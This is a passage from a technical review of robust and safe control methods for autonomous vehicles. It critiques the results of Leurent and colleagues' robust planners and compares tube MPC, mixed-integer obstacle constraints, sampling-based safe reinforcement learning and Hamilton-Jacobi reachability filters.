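The robust controller had no collisions and a much better worst run than the nominal one, but its average return was 0.8 points lower. The evidence that it is safer is weak. If two controllers had the same true collision rate, a split at least as uneven as 0 against 4 in 100 runs each would occur about 12% of the time (Fisher's exact test). At the observed collision rates, about 150 runs per controller would have brought this probability below 5%. The difference from the DQN, which had 6 collisions, is stronger evidence, with a probability of about 3%. Having no collisions in 100 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3%.

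The loss in average return is better established than the gain in safety. The standard deviations are 1.5 for the robust controller and 2.0 for the nominal one, so the difference of 0.8 in average return is more than three standard errors.

The returns exceed 10, the maximum for a discounted sum, so they are probably plain sums over runs of at least 15 steps. If so, the table reports a different quantity from the one the planner maximises. Even if the odd setting of 0.9 for the error probability means a confidence level of 90%, the theorem allows the friction set to exclude the true friction in 10 runs out of 100. The guarantee alone therefore can't explain the perfect record, and the conservative boxes probably helped.

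Leurent and colleagues also plot how much reward each controller loses compared with an oracle that has a large planning budget. The robust controller's average loss falls as it collects observations, even though the conditions of the second theorem don't hold. They attribute this to growing confidence in the model. Progress towards the goal could also explain part of the fall, because the loss is measured afresh from each state along the run, and a vehicle that has already passed the obstacle has less reward left to lose. The nominal controller has a lower average loss than the robust controller but a higher worst-case loss.

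It would have been useful to include a nominal planner that treats the obstacle as slightly larger than it is. Engineers often add such a fixed margin, and it takes almost no computation. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the safety comes from intervals that adapt to the data and how much comes simply from keeping farther away.

### Sampling whole plans

Sampling-based predictive control can also plan with discontinuous costs. Its best-known form, model predictive path integral control, makes many random variants of the current plan. It simulates each variant, weights it by exp(S/λ), where S is the variant's total reward and λ is a constant, and takes the weighted average of their controls as the new plan. The vehicle carries out the first control, and the process repeats. The method never differentiates the reward, so the reward can have jumps, and the controls can take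 any value instead of only four.

It also uses its computation differently. A hundred expansions with four actions require 400 simulated steps, enough for 20 sampled plans of 20 steps each. At that length, the rewards beyond the end of the plan total at most 1.2 points out of 10, compared with 6.6 for the uniform tree. But there is no guarantee that a good plan is among the 20, whereas the tree search has a bound on its loss. In practice the simulations can run in parallel, so a controller can sample far more than 20 plans.

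Averaging brings back the difficulty with choosing a side. If the best samples push up and down with equal force and have equal rewards, their average has no sideways push, and the resulting plan drives into the obstacle. If the reward on one side is 0.5 higher and λ = 1, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38, and the average sideways push is only 0.24 of full force. With λ = 0.1, the better side gets more than 99% of the weight. A small λ therefore nearly selects a single plan, but the result then depends on a few lucky samples.

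Ordinary sampling simulates each plan with one model, so on its own it is a nominal controller. The method of Prajapat and colleagues, described in the previous section, is one way to account for model error. Another is to keep the interval predictor and replace only the search. The inequality Vˢ(u) ≤ Vʳ(u) holds for every control sequence, however it was found, so a designer could score each sample by its surrogate value, average the best ones, and run the predictor again on the result. This final check is needed because the average of two safe plans may not be safe.

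## Crossing an intersection when other drivers' routes are unknown

In the second experiment of Leurent and colleagues' 2020 paper, a self-driving car has to cross an intersection without traffic lights, among cars whose destinations are unknown. They represent the possible destinations with a finite list of models instead of an interval. An interval works for unknown friction because every value between two plausible coefficients is also plausible. It works badly for a car that may turn left or go straight on, because the car won't take a path halfway between, and a box around both routes would cover most of the junction.

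### The traffic as one system

The state contains two position coordinates, a forward speed and a heading for each vehicle. With V other vehicles, it has 4V + 4 entries, or 44 when there are ten of them.

The self-driving car follows a fixed path and chooses only whether to speed up, slow down or keep its speed. Each action sets the target speed for a linear controller that drives the car. The reward is 1 at full speed, 0 after a collision and 0.5 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, driving at full speed forever gives a discounted return of 10, and never reaching full speed gives 5 if the car avoids collisions. The car can pass ahead of a crossing vehicle or behind it, a choice of timing that corresponds to the choice between left and right in the obstacle task.

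Five unknown coefficients describe each driver. Three determine how strongly the driver accelerates towards the speed limit, brakes behind a slower car and restores a safe gap. The other two determine how sharply the driver steers back to the centre of the lane and realigns with its direction. A model of V vehicles therefore has 5V unknowns, whereas estimating every entry of the state matrix would involve about 16V². For ten vehicles, that is 50 unknowns instead of about 1,600. The drivers in the model also react to the vehicle in front, so the planner can predict how its own braking will affect the car behind.

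This compact form requires a known route, because the steering terms measure a driver's distance from the centreline of the lane they are following. Leurent and colleagues therefore use one model per possible route for every car approaching the intersection. If each combination of routes counts as a model, four cars with three possible routes each give 81 models.

The simulated cars follow nonlinear equations, which Leurent and colleagues linearise around the centre and direction of the lane. The proof that the surrogate value is a lower bound doesn't cover the error from this approximation.

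### Rejecting a route

The planner tests each model against the next measurement. The earlier observations give a set of plausible coefficients, and because the dynamics are linear, this set maps to a polytope of possible rates of change. Adding every allowed noise value gives a larger polytope. If the next measurement falls outside this larger polytope, no plausible coefficients explain the data, and the planner drops the model. Linear programming can do this test in polynomial time.

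Suppose a car is in the centre of its lane and points straight along it. The straight-on model predicts a turning rate of 0, whatever the driver's coefficients. If the noise is at most 0.1 radians per second, a measured rate of 0.3 rules this model out. Suppose the left-turn model's lane points 0.5 radians to the left and its steering coefficient is between 0.4 and 1. It predicts a rate between 0.2 and 0.5, which is consistent with the measurement. Both models predict the same motion until the lanes separate, so the test can't reject either before then.

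The guarantee no longer holds if the planner drops the true route, so the test requires the noise to be bounded. The Gaussian noise in the experiments is unbounded. With a limit of two standard deviations, about one reading in 22 would fall outside the limit even if the model's predictions were exact, and the planner would have a 61% chance of dropping the true route within 20 readings. A limit of four standard deviations reduces this chance to about 0.1%, but a car then has to turn more clearly before the planner can exclude the other routes.

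### The worst total over the remaining routes

The planner searches a tree of action sequences as in the obstacle task, but each node now stores one traffic state for every remaining model. For a plan a of h steps, the upper bound is

B(a) = min over m of Σ γⁿRₙᵐ(a) + γʰ/(1 − γ), summing over n = 0, …, h − 1

where Rₙᵐ(a) is the reward at step n under model m. The minimum comes after the sum, so each car keeps one route for the whole run. Leurent, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, an earlier version of this method, point out that such a set of models is generally not rectangular. The robust Bellman equation then fails, which is why the search compares whole sequences instead of building up values state by state.

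Each expansion requires M times as many simulations with M models as with one. With 81 models, three actions and the experiment's budget of 100 expansions, the planner simulates 24,300 steps per decision. A plan's reward before a crash depends only on the self-driving car's speed, so the worst combination of routes is the one with the earliest crash. The planner could therefore test the 12 individual routes instead of the 81 combinations, provided that the cars don't influence one another, as they do when drivers brake for each other.

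Leurent and colleagues prove that the search converges at the same rate as the single-model planner. As the computation budget grows, it recovers the exact robust optimum over action sequences, because the planner can simulate every model on a finite list. For continuous unknowns like friction, the planner has to enclose the possible models in a box, so more computation only leads to the best surrogate value.

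The exact result applies to deterministic models without unknown coefficients. At the intersection, both the drivers' routes and their coefficients are unknown, so the planner runs an interval predictor for each route and uses the pessimistic rewards in the formula above. Using boxes still loses some value, but no box has to cover two routes.

### Why separate solutions fail

Finding the best plan for each model and then choosing among those plans can miss the robust choice. Suppose going left earns 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, going right earns 0 and 1, and waiting earns 0.6 in both. Going left is best in the first model and going right is best in the second, but each guarantees only 0. Waiting is the robust choice because it guarantees 0.6, though it is best in neither model.

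Comparing first actions by their worst value across the separate solutions can also fail. Suppose the car first decides whether to enter the junction or wait, and picks a side only after entering. In the solution for the first model, the car enters and goes left, and in the solution for the second, it enters and goes right, so entering appears to be worth 1 in both models, which is more than 0.6. But a fixed plan has to specify one side in advance, and either side earns 0 in one of the models. The 2019 and 2020 papers both warn against this mistake with a similar counter-example.

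### Results at the intersection

Leurent and colleagues ran each controller 100 times. One nominal planner knew every car's true route, and the other picked the route with the smallest prediction error. As in the obstacle task, a DQN trained for 3,000 runs beforehand, and it collided about 1,058 times during this training.

| Controller | Knowledge of routes | Runs with a collision | Worst return | Average return |
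|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | true | 0% | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Nominal 1 | true | 4% | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Nominal 2 | best guess | 33% | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Robust | all routes not yet rejected | 0% | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| DQN | none given | 3% | 5.4 | 6.3 |

The robust planner had no collisions, compared with 33 for the planner that has to guess the other drivers' routes, and its average return was 0.7 higher. If the two had the same true collision rate, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a billion trials. Guessing does so badly partly because all routes fit the data about equally well until a car starts to turn, when there may be little time left to brake. Leurent and colleagues conclude that the robust planner avoids collisions but has a lower average return, which is true only in comparison with the nominal planner that knows the routes. No real car has this information, so the fair comparison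 is with the planner that guesses.

The evidence that the robust planner outperforms the other two controllers is weaker. The differences of 3 and 4 collisions in 100 runs could easily be due to chance, although the robust planner's average return is clearly higher than the DQN's.

The listed standard deviations of the returns, 1.5 for the first nominal planner and 0.3 for the second, appear to be swapped. The second planner crashes in a third of its runs and has a worst return of 3.5, so a standard deviation of 0.3 seems too small. If its crashed runs earned about 4.4 and the others 7.4, its average return would be 6.4 and the standard deviation 1.4. The robust planner's lead over the second planner is more than four standard errors with either value.

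An earlier roundabout test, in the 2019 paper by Leurent and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. The other drivers' routes were again unknown, but the rest of their behaviour was fixed, and the nominal planner used a model drawn at random. Over 100 runs, the average return was 10.78 for the robust planner, 8.85 for the nominal planner and 10.84 for an oracle. Their worst returns were 8.99, 2.09 and 9.83 respectively. In that task, the robust planner's average return was therefore almost as high as the oracle's.

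Neither experiment includes a planner that weights all routes by probability. Such a planner would also brake for a likely crossing car, so the results don't separate the benefit of planning for the worst route from the benefit of considering more than one route.

### Fixed sequences and reactive plans

The robust value still underestimates what the car can achieve, because it is calculated over fixed action sequences. In the example with two sides, entering would guarantee 1 if the car could see which model was true before picking a side.

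Suppose the self-driving car can reach the junction at step 3 at the earliest. Another car will block the crossing point during steps 3 to 5 if it goes straight, and during steps 6 to 8 if it turns. The other car's route becomes visible just before step 3. Driving slowly for n steps and at full speed afterwards is worth 5 + 5 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Plan | If the other car goes straight on | If it turns | Guaranteed value |
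|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: cross at step 9 | 6.94 | 6.94 | 6.94 |
| Reactive: cross at step 6 or step 3, depending on the route | 7.66 | 8.65 | 7.66 |

Replanning recovers the whole difference here. Both plans begin with three slow steps, and by the end of them the planner has rejected one of the routes and can choose the right moment to cross. But replanning can't undo a first action that the planner chose because it undervalued waiting. If the car could also turn into a side road with a guaranteed value of 7.2, the planner would choose that over waiting, which it values at 6.94 but which would actually guarantee 7.66. Leurent and colleagues say in their talk that when there are many vehicles, the robust car waits until the intersection is clear.

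Reactive plans have since become a research field. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews planners that use a shared trunk followed by branches. The trunk is a single sequence of controls that applies until observations distinguish the possible behaviours, and each branch then continues the plan for one behaviour. In the example, the trunk is the three slow steps. A typical planner minimises a weighted average of the branches' costs and requires every branch to be collision-free. The weights can reflect how likely each behaviour is, so an unlikely manoeuvre has little effect on how fast the car drives, but the plan must still be safe if that manoeuvre happens.

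The number of branches can grow exponentially. Three possible behaviours at each of five steps would give 243 branches, so planners usually stop branching after a few steps. They also need to predict when the behaviours will become distinguishable, because a plan that branches too early relies on information the car won't have yet, while one that branches too late is about as cautious as a fixed sequence. According to Zheng and colleagues, some recent planners choose the branching time while driving rather than in advance.

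Some of these methods come with guarantees. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2025 planner by Geurts and co-authors for merging into traffic. Every plan must end in one of two separate safe sets, one behind the other vehicle and one ahead of it, which ensures that a feasible plan still exists at the next step. Zheng and colleagues also cite a 2026 method by Nyberg and co-authors that guarantees the vehicle can brake in time for cars hidden from view, without assuming that a hidden car is always there.

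Other planners take the list of behaviours from a learned predictor. *CoPlanner* (2025) describes a planner that generates several joint futures for all the traffic, checks a short first segment for safety, and starts every candidate plan with that segment. In *CogDrive* (2025), an emergency branch covers all predicted behaviours, while a nominal branch follows the one that currently fits best. Such plans protect only against behaviours on the list, and a learned predictor may omit what a driver actually does, such as a U-turn. A hand-written list of routes can have the same gap, but the rejection test could reveal it, because a driver who makes a U-turn would eventually contradict every model.

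## Quadratic costs with the obstacle written as a constraint

The planners in the last two sections put the whole task, including collisions, into one bounded reward. Control engineers usually keep a quadratic cost for progress towards the target and write the obstacle as a constraint, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. Constraints can describe non-convex free space with an obstacle in the middle, although Leurent and colleagues set such controllers aside because their safe region is often convex.

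### Predictive control and the tube

Model predictive control (MPC) plans a fixed number of steps ahead, applies the first control, measures the new state and plans again. With linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and linear inequality constraints, each planning problem is a quadratic programme, a type of convex problem that standard software solves quickly.

If a plan passes close to a limit, a disturbance can push the system over it. Robust tube MPC prevents this by splitting the control into two parts. The planner computes a nominal path z and controls v as if there were no disturbance, and feedback corrects the gap between the real state and that path:

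u = v − K(x − z)

In the small example, where xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + uₙ + wₙ, the error e = x − z follows eₙ₊₁ = (1 − K)eₙ + wₙ. With the LQR gain of 0.618 and disturbances of at most 0.1, an error of size E becomes at most 0.382E + 0.1 at the next step. This bound equals E when E = 0.1/0.618 = 0.162, so an error that starts within 0.162 stays within 0.162. The tube is the band within this distance of the nominal path, and the planner must leave that much clearance. If the real state must stay below 3, the planner keeps the nominal state below 2.838. Without feedback, the error could reach 2 after 20 steps.

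The correction can use up to 0.618 × 0.162 = 0.1 of the control. If the control is limited to 1, the nominal plan can use only 0.9. A gain of 1 would need the same reserve but shrink the tube to 0.1, so the gain with the lowest quadratic cost doesn't give the narrowest tube.

Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, choose the feedback to keep the tube small. Their example has a position limit of 1.85, a velocity limit of 2, a control limit of 2.4 and disturbances of up to 0.5 in each state variable. The feedback they list gives a tube that extends 0.925 in position and 1 in velocity, which is half the distance from the target to each limit. It also reserves 0.88 of the control. The planning problem is still a quadratic programme, only slightly more complex than the one without disturbances. *Robust model predictive control of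 constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (2005) also lets the planner choose where the nominal path starts.

A designer can treat unknown friction as a disturbance. If the friction is between 0.5 and 1 and the plan assumes 0.75, the error at speed 1 acts like a force of up to 0.25. Combined with gusts of 0.1, this makes the tube 3.5 times as wide as the gusts alone would. Measurements that reduce the uncertainty in the friction make the tube narrower.

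### A safe plan today leaves one tomorrow

There may be no plan that satisfies all of a planner's hard constraints. Benders, Ferranti and Köhler (2025) point out in *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that the robot then has no known control to apply. They therefore consider safe deployment to require recursive feasibility, the guarantee that if an acceptable plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step.

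The guarantee depends on a terminal set, a set of states in which every plan must end. Once the system is in this set, a known simple controller must be able to keep it there without violating a constraint. At the next step, the planner can drop the part of the old plan already carried out and add one step of the simple controller at the end. In tube MPC, the real state is still inside the tube around the old plan, whatever the disturbance was, so this extended plan is always available and acceptable, though the planner may find a better one.

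For the vehicle, the terminal set can consist of all states at rest that are far enough from the obstacle. *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020) requires the terminal set to work for every θ that is still possible. This set does, because with no force the nominal vehicle stays at rest whatever the friction is. The terminal condition also rules out plans like the earlier one that ended too close to a wall to brake. However, the vehicle must always be able to stop within the planning horizon, which limits its speed to about 1.3 when the friction is 0.5 and the horizon is one time unit.

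Benders and colleagues warn that moving obstacles can break the guarantee, because the old plan may violate the new constraints. One remedy is to assume that each obstacle will be inside a known region at each future time. At the intersection, such a region would have to cover every route another car might take, which would make the plans conservative.

### Binary variables for the choice of side

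Linear constraints alone, like convex costs, can't leave the controller free to pass the obstacle on either side. If the constraints allow a plan that passes on the left and one that passes on the right, they also allow the average of the two, which may hit the obstacle.

The usual solution is to add variables that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a square encloses the obstacle at (−2.5, 0), from −3 to −2 along x and from −0.5 to 0.5 along y. A position is outside the square if it satisfies at least one of four inequalities: p_x ≤ −3, p_x ≥ −2, p_y ≥ 0.5 or p_y ≤ −0.5. A binary variable switches each one on or off. The first becomes

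p_x ≤ −3 + M(1 − b₁), where b₁ is 0 or 1

and M is a large number such as 100. If b₁ = 1, the inequality applies. If b₁ = 0, it only requires p_x ≤ 97, which has no practical effect. The condition b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ ≥ 1 keeps at least one inequality switched on. *A Hybrid Learning-to-Optimize Framework for Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming* (2025) uses this formulation with a quadratic cost, and needs four binary variables per obstacle at each time step. A 20-step plan past one obstacle therefore has 80.

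Each choice of the binary variables leaves an ordinary quadratic programme with a convex value function. The full problem's value function is the minimum of these functions at each state, so it can have the ridge behind the obstacle that a single quadratic lacks.

Like the interval planner's guarantee, these constraints apply only at the time steps. In the small example, the LQR moves a vehicle from (−5, 0) to (−1.91, 0). Both positions are outside the square, so the plan satisfies the constraints even though the vehicle drives through the obstacle. *Tailored Presolve Techniques in Branch-and-Bound Method for Fast Mixed-Integer Optimal Control Applications* (2022) adds margins to the obstacles to allow for such errors. Another fix is to require each pair of consecutive positions to satisfy the same inequality, which keeps the straight line between them outside the square. The table shows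 the best plans for the quadratic cost x² + u² in each coordinate.

| Constraint | Next two positions from (−5, 0) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None, or at the time steps only | (−1.91, 0), (−0.73, 0) | 40.5 |
| Consecutive positions share an inequality | (−3, 0.5), (−1.15, 0.5) | 44.5 |
| The same, with a clearance of 0.162 | (−3.16, 0.66), (−1.21, 0.66) | 46.1 |

The vehicle now goes round the obstacle, and its cost is still quadratic. A mirror-image plan below the obstacle has the same cost, and the solver returns one of the two. A controller with a quadratic cost is therefore not limited to stabilisation and tracking if it can also have constraints with binary variables.

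The drawback is computation, since choosing one of four inequalities at each of 20 steps gives about a trillion combinations. Solvers discard most of them in large groups by showing that no plan in a group can beat the best one found so far, but the problem is NP-hard and the worst case remains slow. *Trajectory planning with a dynamic obstacle clustering strategy using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2020) calls the computation time prohibitive for tens of obstacles and groups the obstacles into clusters. *Temporal Cascading of Planning and Control for Quadrotor MPC* (2025) reports planning times below one second with 50 obstacles, after pruning and preprocessing.

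*Real-time Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming for Vehicle Decision Making and Motion Planning* (2023) uses the same four-way choice to steer a car around other traffic. It can also close an intersection for a given period, so the car has to wait. However, it assumes that the planner is given the other vehicles' future motion, which was not available to the planner in the intersection experiment.

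### Searching over regions of free space

A planner can often reduce the number of choices by describing the free space instead of the obstacles. The free space around the square consists of four overlapping convex regions: left, right, above and below. If each region is a node in a graph, with links between regions that overlap, there are only two direct routes from left to right, however many time steps the plan has. Finding the best path through a chosen sequence of regions is a convex problem.

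*Implicit Graph Search for Planning on Graphs of Convex Sets* (2024) looks for a path that stays within the union of such regions, respects speed limits and minimises a weighted sum of length and travel time. Finding the best path is still NP-hard in general, so Marcucci and co-authors relax the problem into a convex one by letting the planner select regions fractionally. *ADMM-based Continuous Trajectory Optimization in Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) describes this relaxation as tight in practice, meaning that its optimal cost is usually close to that of the original problem. But the relaxation can't handle limits on derivatives beyond velocity. This is a serious restriction for the running example, because the vehicle's force limit is a limit on acceleration.

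Other recent work extends the graphs themselves. *GCS-Bridging* (2026) restores connections between regions that don't meet, and *Spatiotemporal and Multi-Robot Motion Planning on Graphs of Space-Time Convex Sets* (2026) adds time as a dimension.

### A path planner above a quadratic tracker

Engineers can also leave the choice of side to a separate path planner. In the scheme of Benders and colleagues, the planner supplies a reference path and an MPC tracker minimises the squared distance from it. The tracker needs no binary variables, because at each future time it must stay inside a single convex polygon of free space. The robot must be able to follow the reference path, which must also leave enough clearance for tracking errors. Benders and colleagues note that generating such a path is not trivial.

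The path planner therefore makes the non-convex choice, and the tracker solves a problem well suited to a quadratic cost. A tracker that must also choose the route can get stuck in local minima, as a drone did in the quadrotor simulations of *Temporal Cascading* when its MPC had to avoid cubes directly. Enclosing the cubes in spheres got the drone past them, but at a large distance. Smoothing the obstacles progressively along the prediction horizon let it pass close by without getting stuck.

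*Robust Convex Model Predictive Control with collision avoidance guarantees for robot manipulators* (2025) keeps the problem convex by placing balls of free space around the previous trajectory. The robot starts at rest, and staying at rest is always an acceptable first plan. Because the balls follow the previous trajectory, each new plan passes obstacles on the same side as the last one.

The method of Leurent and colleagues has a similar hierarchy, but because it uses a bounded reward, the designer does not have to divide the task into a target and constraints. For example, a task with two acceptable destinations would need another binary variable in a quadratic programme, but no change to the search in their method.

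### A general reward with sampled dynamics

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines a general bounded reward with a separate safety constraint. The system runs in episodes of T steps and follows xₙ₊₁ = f(xₙ, uₙ) + wₙ, where f is an unknown, possibly nonlinear function and wₙ is Gaussian noise. Each step has a reward and a bounded safety cost, for example 1 if the system is in collision. The expected total safety cost must stay below a set limit in every episode, including the episodes used for learning.

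The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before learning starts, it draws M complete functions from a Gaussian process, as Prajapat and colleagues do for predictive control.
2. Before each episode, it clips these functions so that they stay within the current confidence bounds on f.
3. It selects the policy with the highest expected reward under the mean model, among those that keep the safety cost below a slightly reduced limit under all M functions.
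4. The policy must also visit states where the model is uncertain enough for the visit to be informative. If the most rewarding safe policy already does this, the requirement changes nothing.
5. It runs the policy and updates the model. When no safe policy is informative enough, learning stops, and the algorithm returns the most rewarding safe policy.

The method is pessimistic about safety but calculates reward with the mean model, whereas the robust value in the running example is pessimistic about both.

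The safety proof relies on at least one sampled function being within a small distance ζ of the true f everywhere. The expected safety costs under the two functions then differ by at most

ζ √d_x T² C/s

where d_x is the number of state variables, C is the highest cost per step and s is the standard deviation of the noise. The algorithm reduces the limit by this amount. The cost may jump at the obstacle's edge, because random noise blurs the jump. A slightly different prediction changes the probability of landing inside the obstacle only slightly. Weak noise blurs the edge less, which is why s is in the denominator.

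This bound is small only if one of the samples matches the true dynamics very closely. For four state variables, 20 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and s = 0.1, it equals 8,000ζ. To keep the reduction in the limit to at most 0.1, one of the samples would have to match the true dynamics to within 0.0000125 everywhere. Like the method of Prajapat and colleagues, this one also needs many samples. If B, the bound on how far the true dynamics can deviate from the prior model, is 2, limiting the chance of missing the true function to 10% requires nearly 6,900 samples, even when ζ is large. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

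The method also needs a policy that is safe, with some margin, under every model the prior allows. A second theorem shows that learning ends after finitely many episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those the algorithm could reach from the initial policies through a continuous series of safe policies. If a car's initial policies pass an obstacle on the left, the algorithm could reach policies that pass on the right through ones that stop in front of the obstacle. An aircraft that can't stop may have no such series, and then the guarantee doesn't cover policies that pass on the other side.

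### Results in simulation and on a race car

In the tests with Gaussian processes, the algorithm had to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, using 30 sampled functions. The rewards were negative quadratics, so these tests combined a quadratic cost with a constraint. Over five random seeds, the algorithm met the safety limit in every episode of both tasks. A version that applied the constraint only to the mean model violated it in both tasks.

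The main tests drew fresh random dynamics at every step, which the theorem doesn't cover. In a comparison of sampling methods, the version the theorem covers also had no violations. A third version, which drew new functions before each episode, had small violations on the cart task. The listed mean of 0.025 and standard deviation of 0.057 imply that only one of the five seeds exceeded the limit of 1.5, by about 0.13.

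In the hardware test, which resembles the running example, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres, with control updates 60 times per second. Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, a change that leaves the method without a safety theorem. They first trained this version on 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe but suboptimal policy, then let it learn on the car for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. The safety cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and its limit of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. The car earned more reward than under the initial policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used only the average cost prediction had higher costs during training.

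This is good evidence that the approach works on a real vehicle with poorly known dynamics, but not that it prevents collisions. The published curves are also averages over three seeds, so a single run could have exceeded the limit even if the average did not. In simulation, the neural-network version stayed within the safety limits on five further tasks, with 25 runs on each.

### When no plan is safe

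A gust stronger than the assumed maximum can push the vehicle out of its tube, possibly to a state from which no plan meets the constraints. A planner with a bounded penalty still returns a plan then. With hard constraints, the designer needs a fallback, such as following the rest of the last acceptable plan. This works if the solver merely failed to find an answer, but such a gust may have made the old plan unsafe.

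Many designers therefore soften the constraint with a slack variable, which measures how far a plan violates it and adds to the cost. *Real-time Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming* lets the designer cap the slack to make avoidance a hard requirement again. A fixed penalty can be too small to prevent collisions, and a reward of zero for collisions can fail in the same way. In the earlier table, going round the obstacle costs 4.0 more than driving through it, so with any smaller penalty the direct route still has the lower total cost. Vignola and colleagues also used a penalty in place of a hard constraint in their pendulum and cart tests, but theirs grew with the size of the violation.

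The methods also describe the risk of a violation differently:

| Method | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Tube MPC | No violation, as long as every disturbance stays within its bounds |
| MPC with chance constraints | A limited probability of violation at each step |
| Vignola and colleagues | With probability at least 1 − 2ε, an expected safety cost within the limit in every episode |

Chance constraints suit Gaussian noise, which has no upper bound. But a 1% risk at each step becomes a 63% risk over 100 steps if the steps are independent. An unlikely disturbance can also leave the controller without an acceptable plan. *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2015) restores recursive feasibility with an extra constraint on the first step, which must hold for the worst disturbance. *Output Feedback Stochastic MPC with Hard Input Constraints* (2023)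 guarantees this only with a chosen probability.

In Vignola and colleagues' guarantee, ε is the probability that the samples miss the true dynamics and, separately, the probability that the confidence bounds miss them. The probability of a collision is a different quantity, which depends on the safety limit. If a run has a cost of 1 when it includes a collision and 0 otherwise, a limit of 0.05 allows collisions in 5% of runs, or nearly four runs in 75 on average.

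## Avoidance as a worst-case game on the distance to failure

A planner that adds up rewards may accept a collision if the rewards at other steps are large enough. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability prevents this by scoring each trajectory only on its closest approach to failure, so good performance at other times cannot offset a collision.

### The margin a controller can guarantee

The designer describes failure with a margin function g(x), usually the signed distance to the set of failure states. g is positive outside the set, 0 on its edge and negative inside. For the obstacle of radius 0.5 at (2, 0), g is the vehicle's distance from (2, 0) minus 0.5. This margin is continuous even at the obstacle's edge, where the collision reward jumps.

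The value V(x) is the smallest margin over all future steps when the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give the equation for a system that moves in steps:

V(x) = min{g(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state)}

The worst moment is either now or later, so V is the smaller of the present margin and the best value the controller can guarantee for the next state. At each step, the disturbance w may respond to the control u. Unlike the robust Bellman equation for summed rewards, this equation has a minimum in place of the addition and no discount factor. In continuous time it becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

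If V(x) ≥ 0, the system is outside the failure set, and some control leads to another state with V ≥ 0 whatever the disturbance does. The same argument applies at that state, so the controller can keep the system safe forever. If V(x) < 0, some disturbance eventually forces the system into the failure set, whatever the controller does. The states with V ≥ 0 therefore form the largest set from which a controller can guarantee safety.

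The value V also accounts for crashes that would happen after a plan ends. In an earlier example, a vehicle half a unit from a long wall approaches it at speed 1.5 and needs 0.76 units to stop. Its current margin is 0.5, but V is −0.26.

### Braking before a line

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s towards a line that it must not cross. Its brakes can decelerate it at up to 5 m/s², but a disturbance, such as a slope or a tailwind, can accelerate it forward at up to 1 m/s². In the worst case the car decelerates at only 4 m/s², so it needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m to stop. Without the disturbance it would need 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m.

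If s is the distance to the line and v the speed, the margin is g = s and the value is

V(s, v) = s − v²/8

At 12.5 m from the line and 10 m/s, V is 0. After one second of full braking against the worst disturbance, the car is 4.5 m from the line, travelling at 6 m/s, and it needs exactly 4.5 m to stop, so V is still 0. A nominal controller that ignores the disturbance starts braking at 10 m, where V is −2.5. In the worst case, the car crosses the line at 4.5 m/s and stops 2.5 m beyond it.

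The required distance grows quickly with the disturbance. A disturbance of 4 m/s² would raise it to 50 m, and at 5 m/s² no distance would be enough.

### From grids to a discounted equation

For a small system, a computer can solve the equation on a grid. It starts with V = g and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, which extends the horizon by one step each time. The starting guess matters because the equation has other solutions. If g never falls below −100, for instance, V = −100 everywhere also satisfies it.

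However, a walking robot with 36 state variables would need about 10⁶¹ grid points at 50 points per axis. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) describes the existing tools as impractical beyond small problems.

Reinforcement learning can train a neural network on sampled transitions instead, but it needs an equation that pulls any initial guess towards the right answer. Fisac and colleagues obtain one by adding a discount factor:

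V(x) = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ min{g(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state)}

As in robust dynamic programming, the factor γ makes the right-hand side a contraction, so the equation has exactly one solution. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues use a related discounted problem for the same reason in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. Fisac and colleagues checked their learned results against analytic and numerical solutions and then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

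Discounting gives early margins some weight even when a later failure is certain, so an unsafe state can receive a positive value. Suppose the car is 12 m from the line at 10 m/s, half a metre too close to stop in time. With full braking and the worst disturbance, its margins at half-second steps are 12, 7.5, 4, 1.5, 0 and −0.5. The true value is −0.5. With γ = 0.9 the discounted value is +2.0, which wrongly marks the state as safe, while with γ = 0.99 it is −0.23. The set of states with V ≥ 0 matches the true safe set only in the limit as γ approaches 1, so researchers often raise γ during training.

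A sum can also represent avoidance if costs outside the failure set cannot offset a failure. If the running cost is 0 outside the set and negative inside, the total is negative exactly when the trajectory enters the set. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a running-cost formulation and proves that its value is negative at exactly the states from which the system can reach the target set. With the simple cost above, however, every safe state has value 0, so the value doesn't show how close a safe state is to an unsafe one.

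### Turning the value into a filter

A safety filter checks the control that a task controller proposes and changes it when necessary. The simplest kind keeps the proposed control if V will be at least 0 at the next state under every disturbance, and otherwise switches to the control with the best worst-case value. Engineers call this filter least restrictive because it lets the task controller act for as long as possible.

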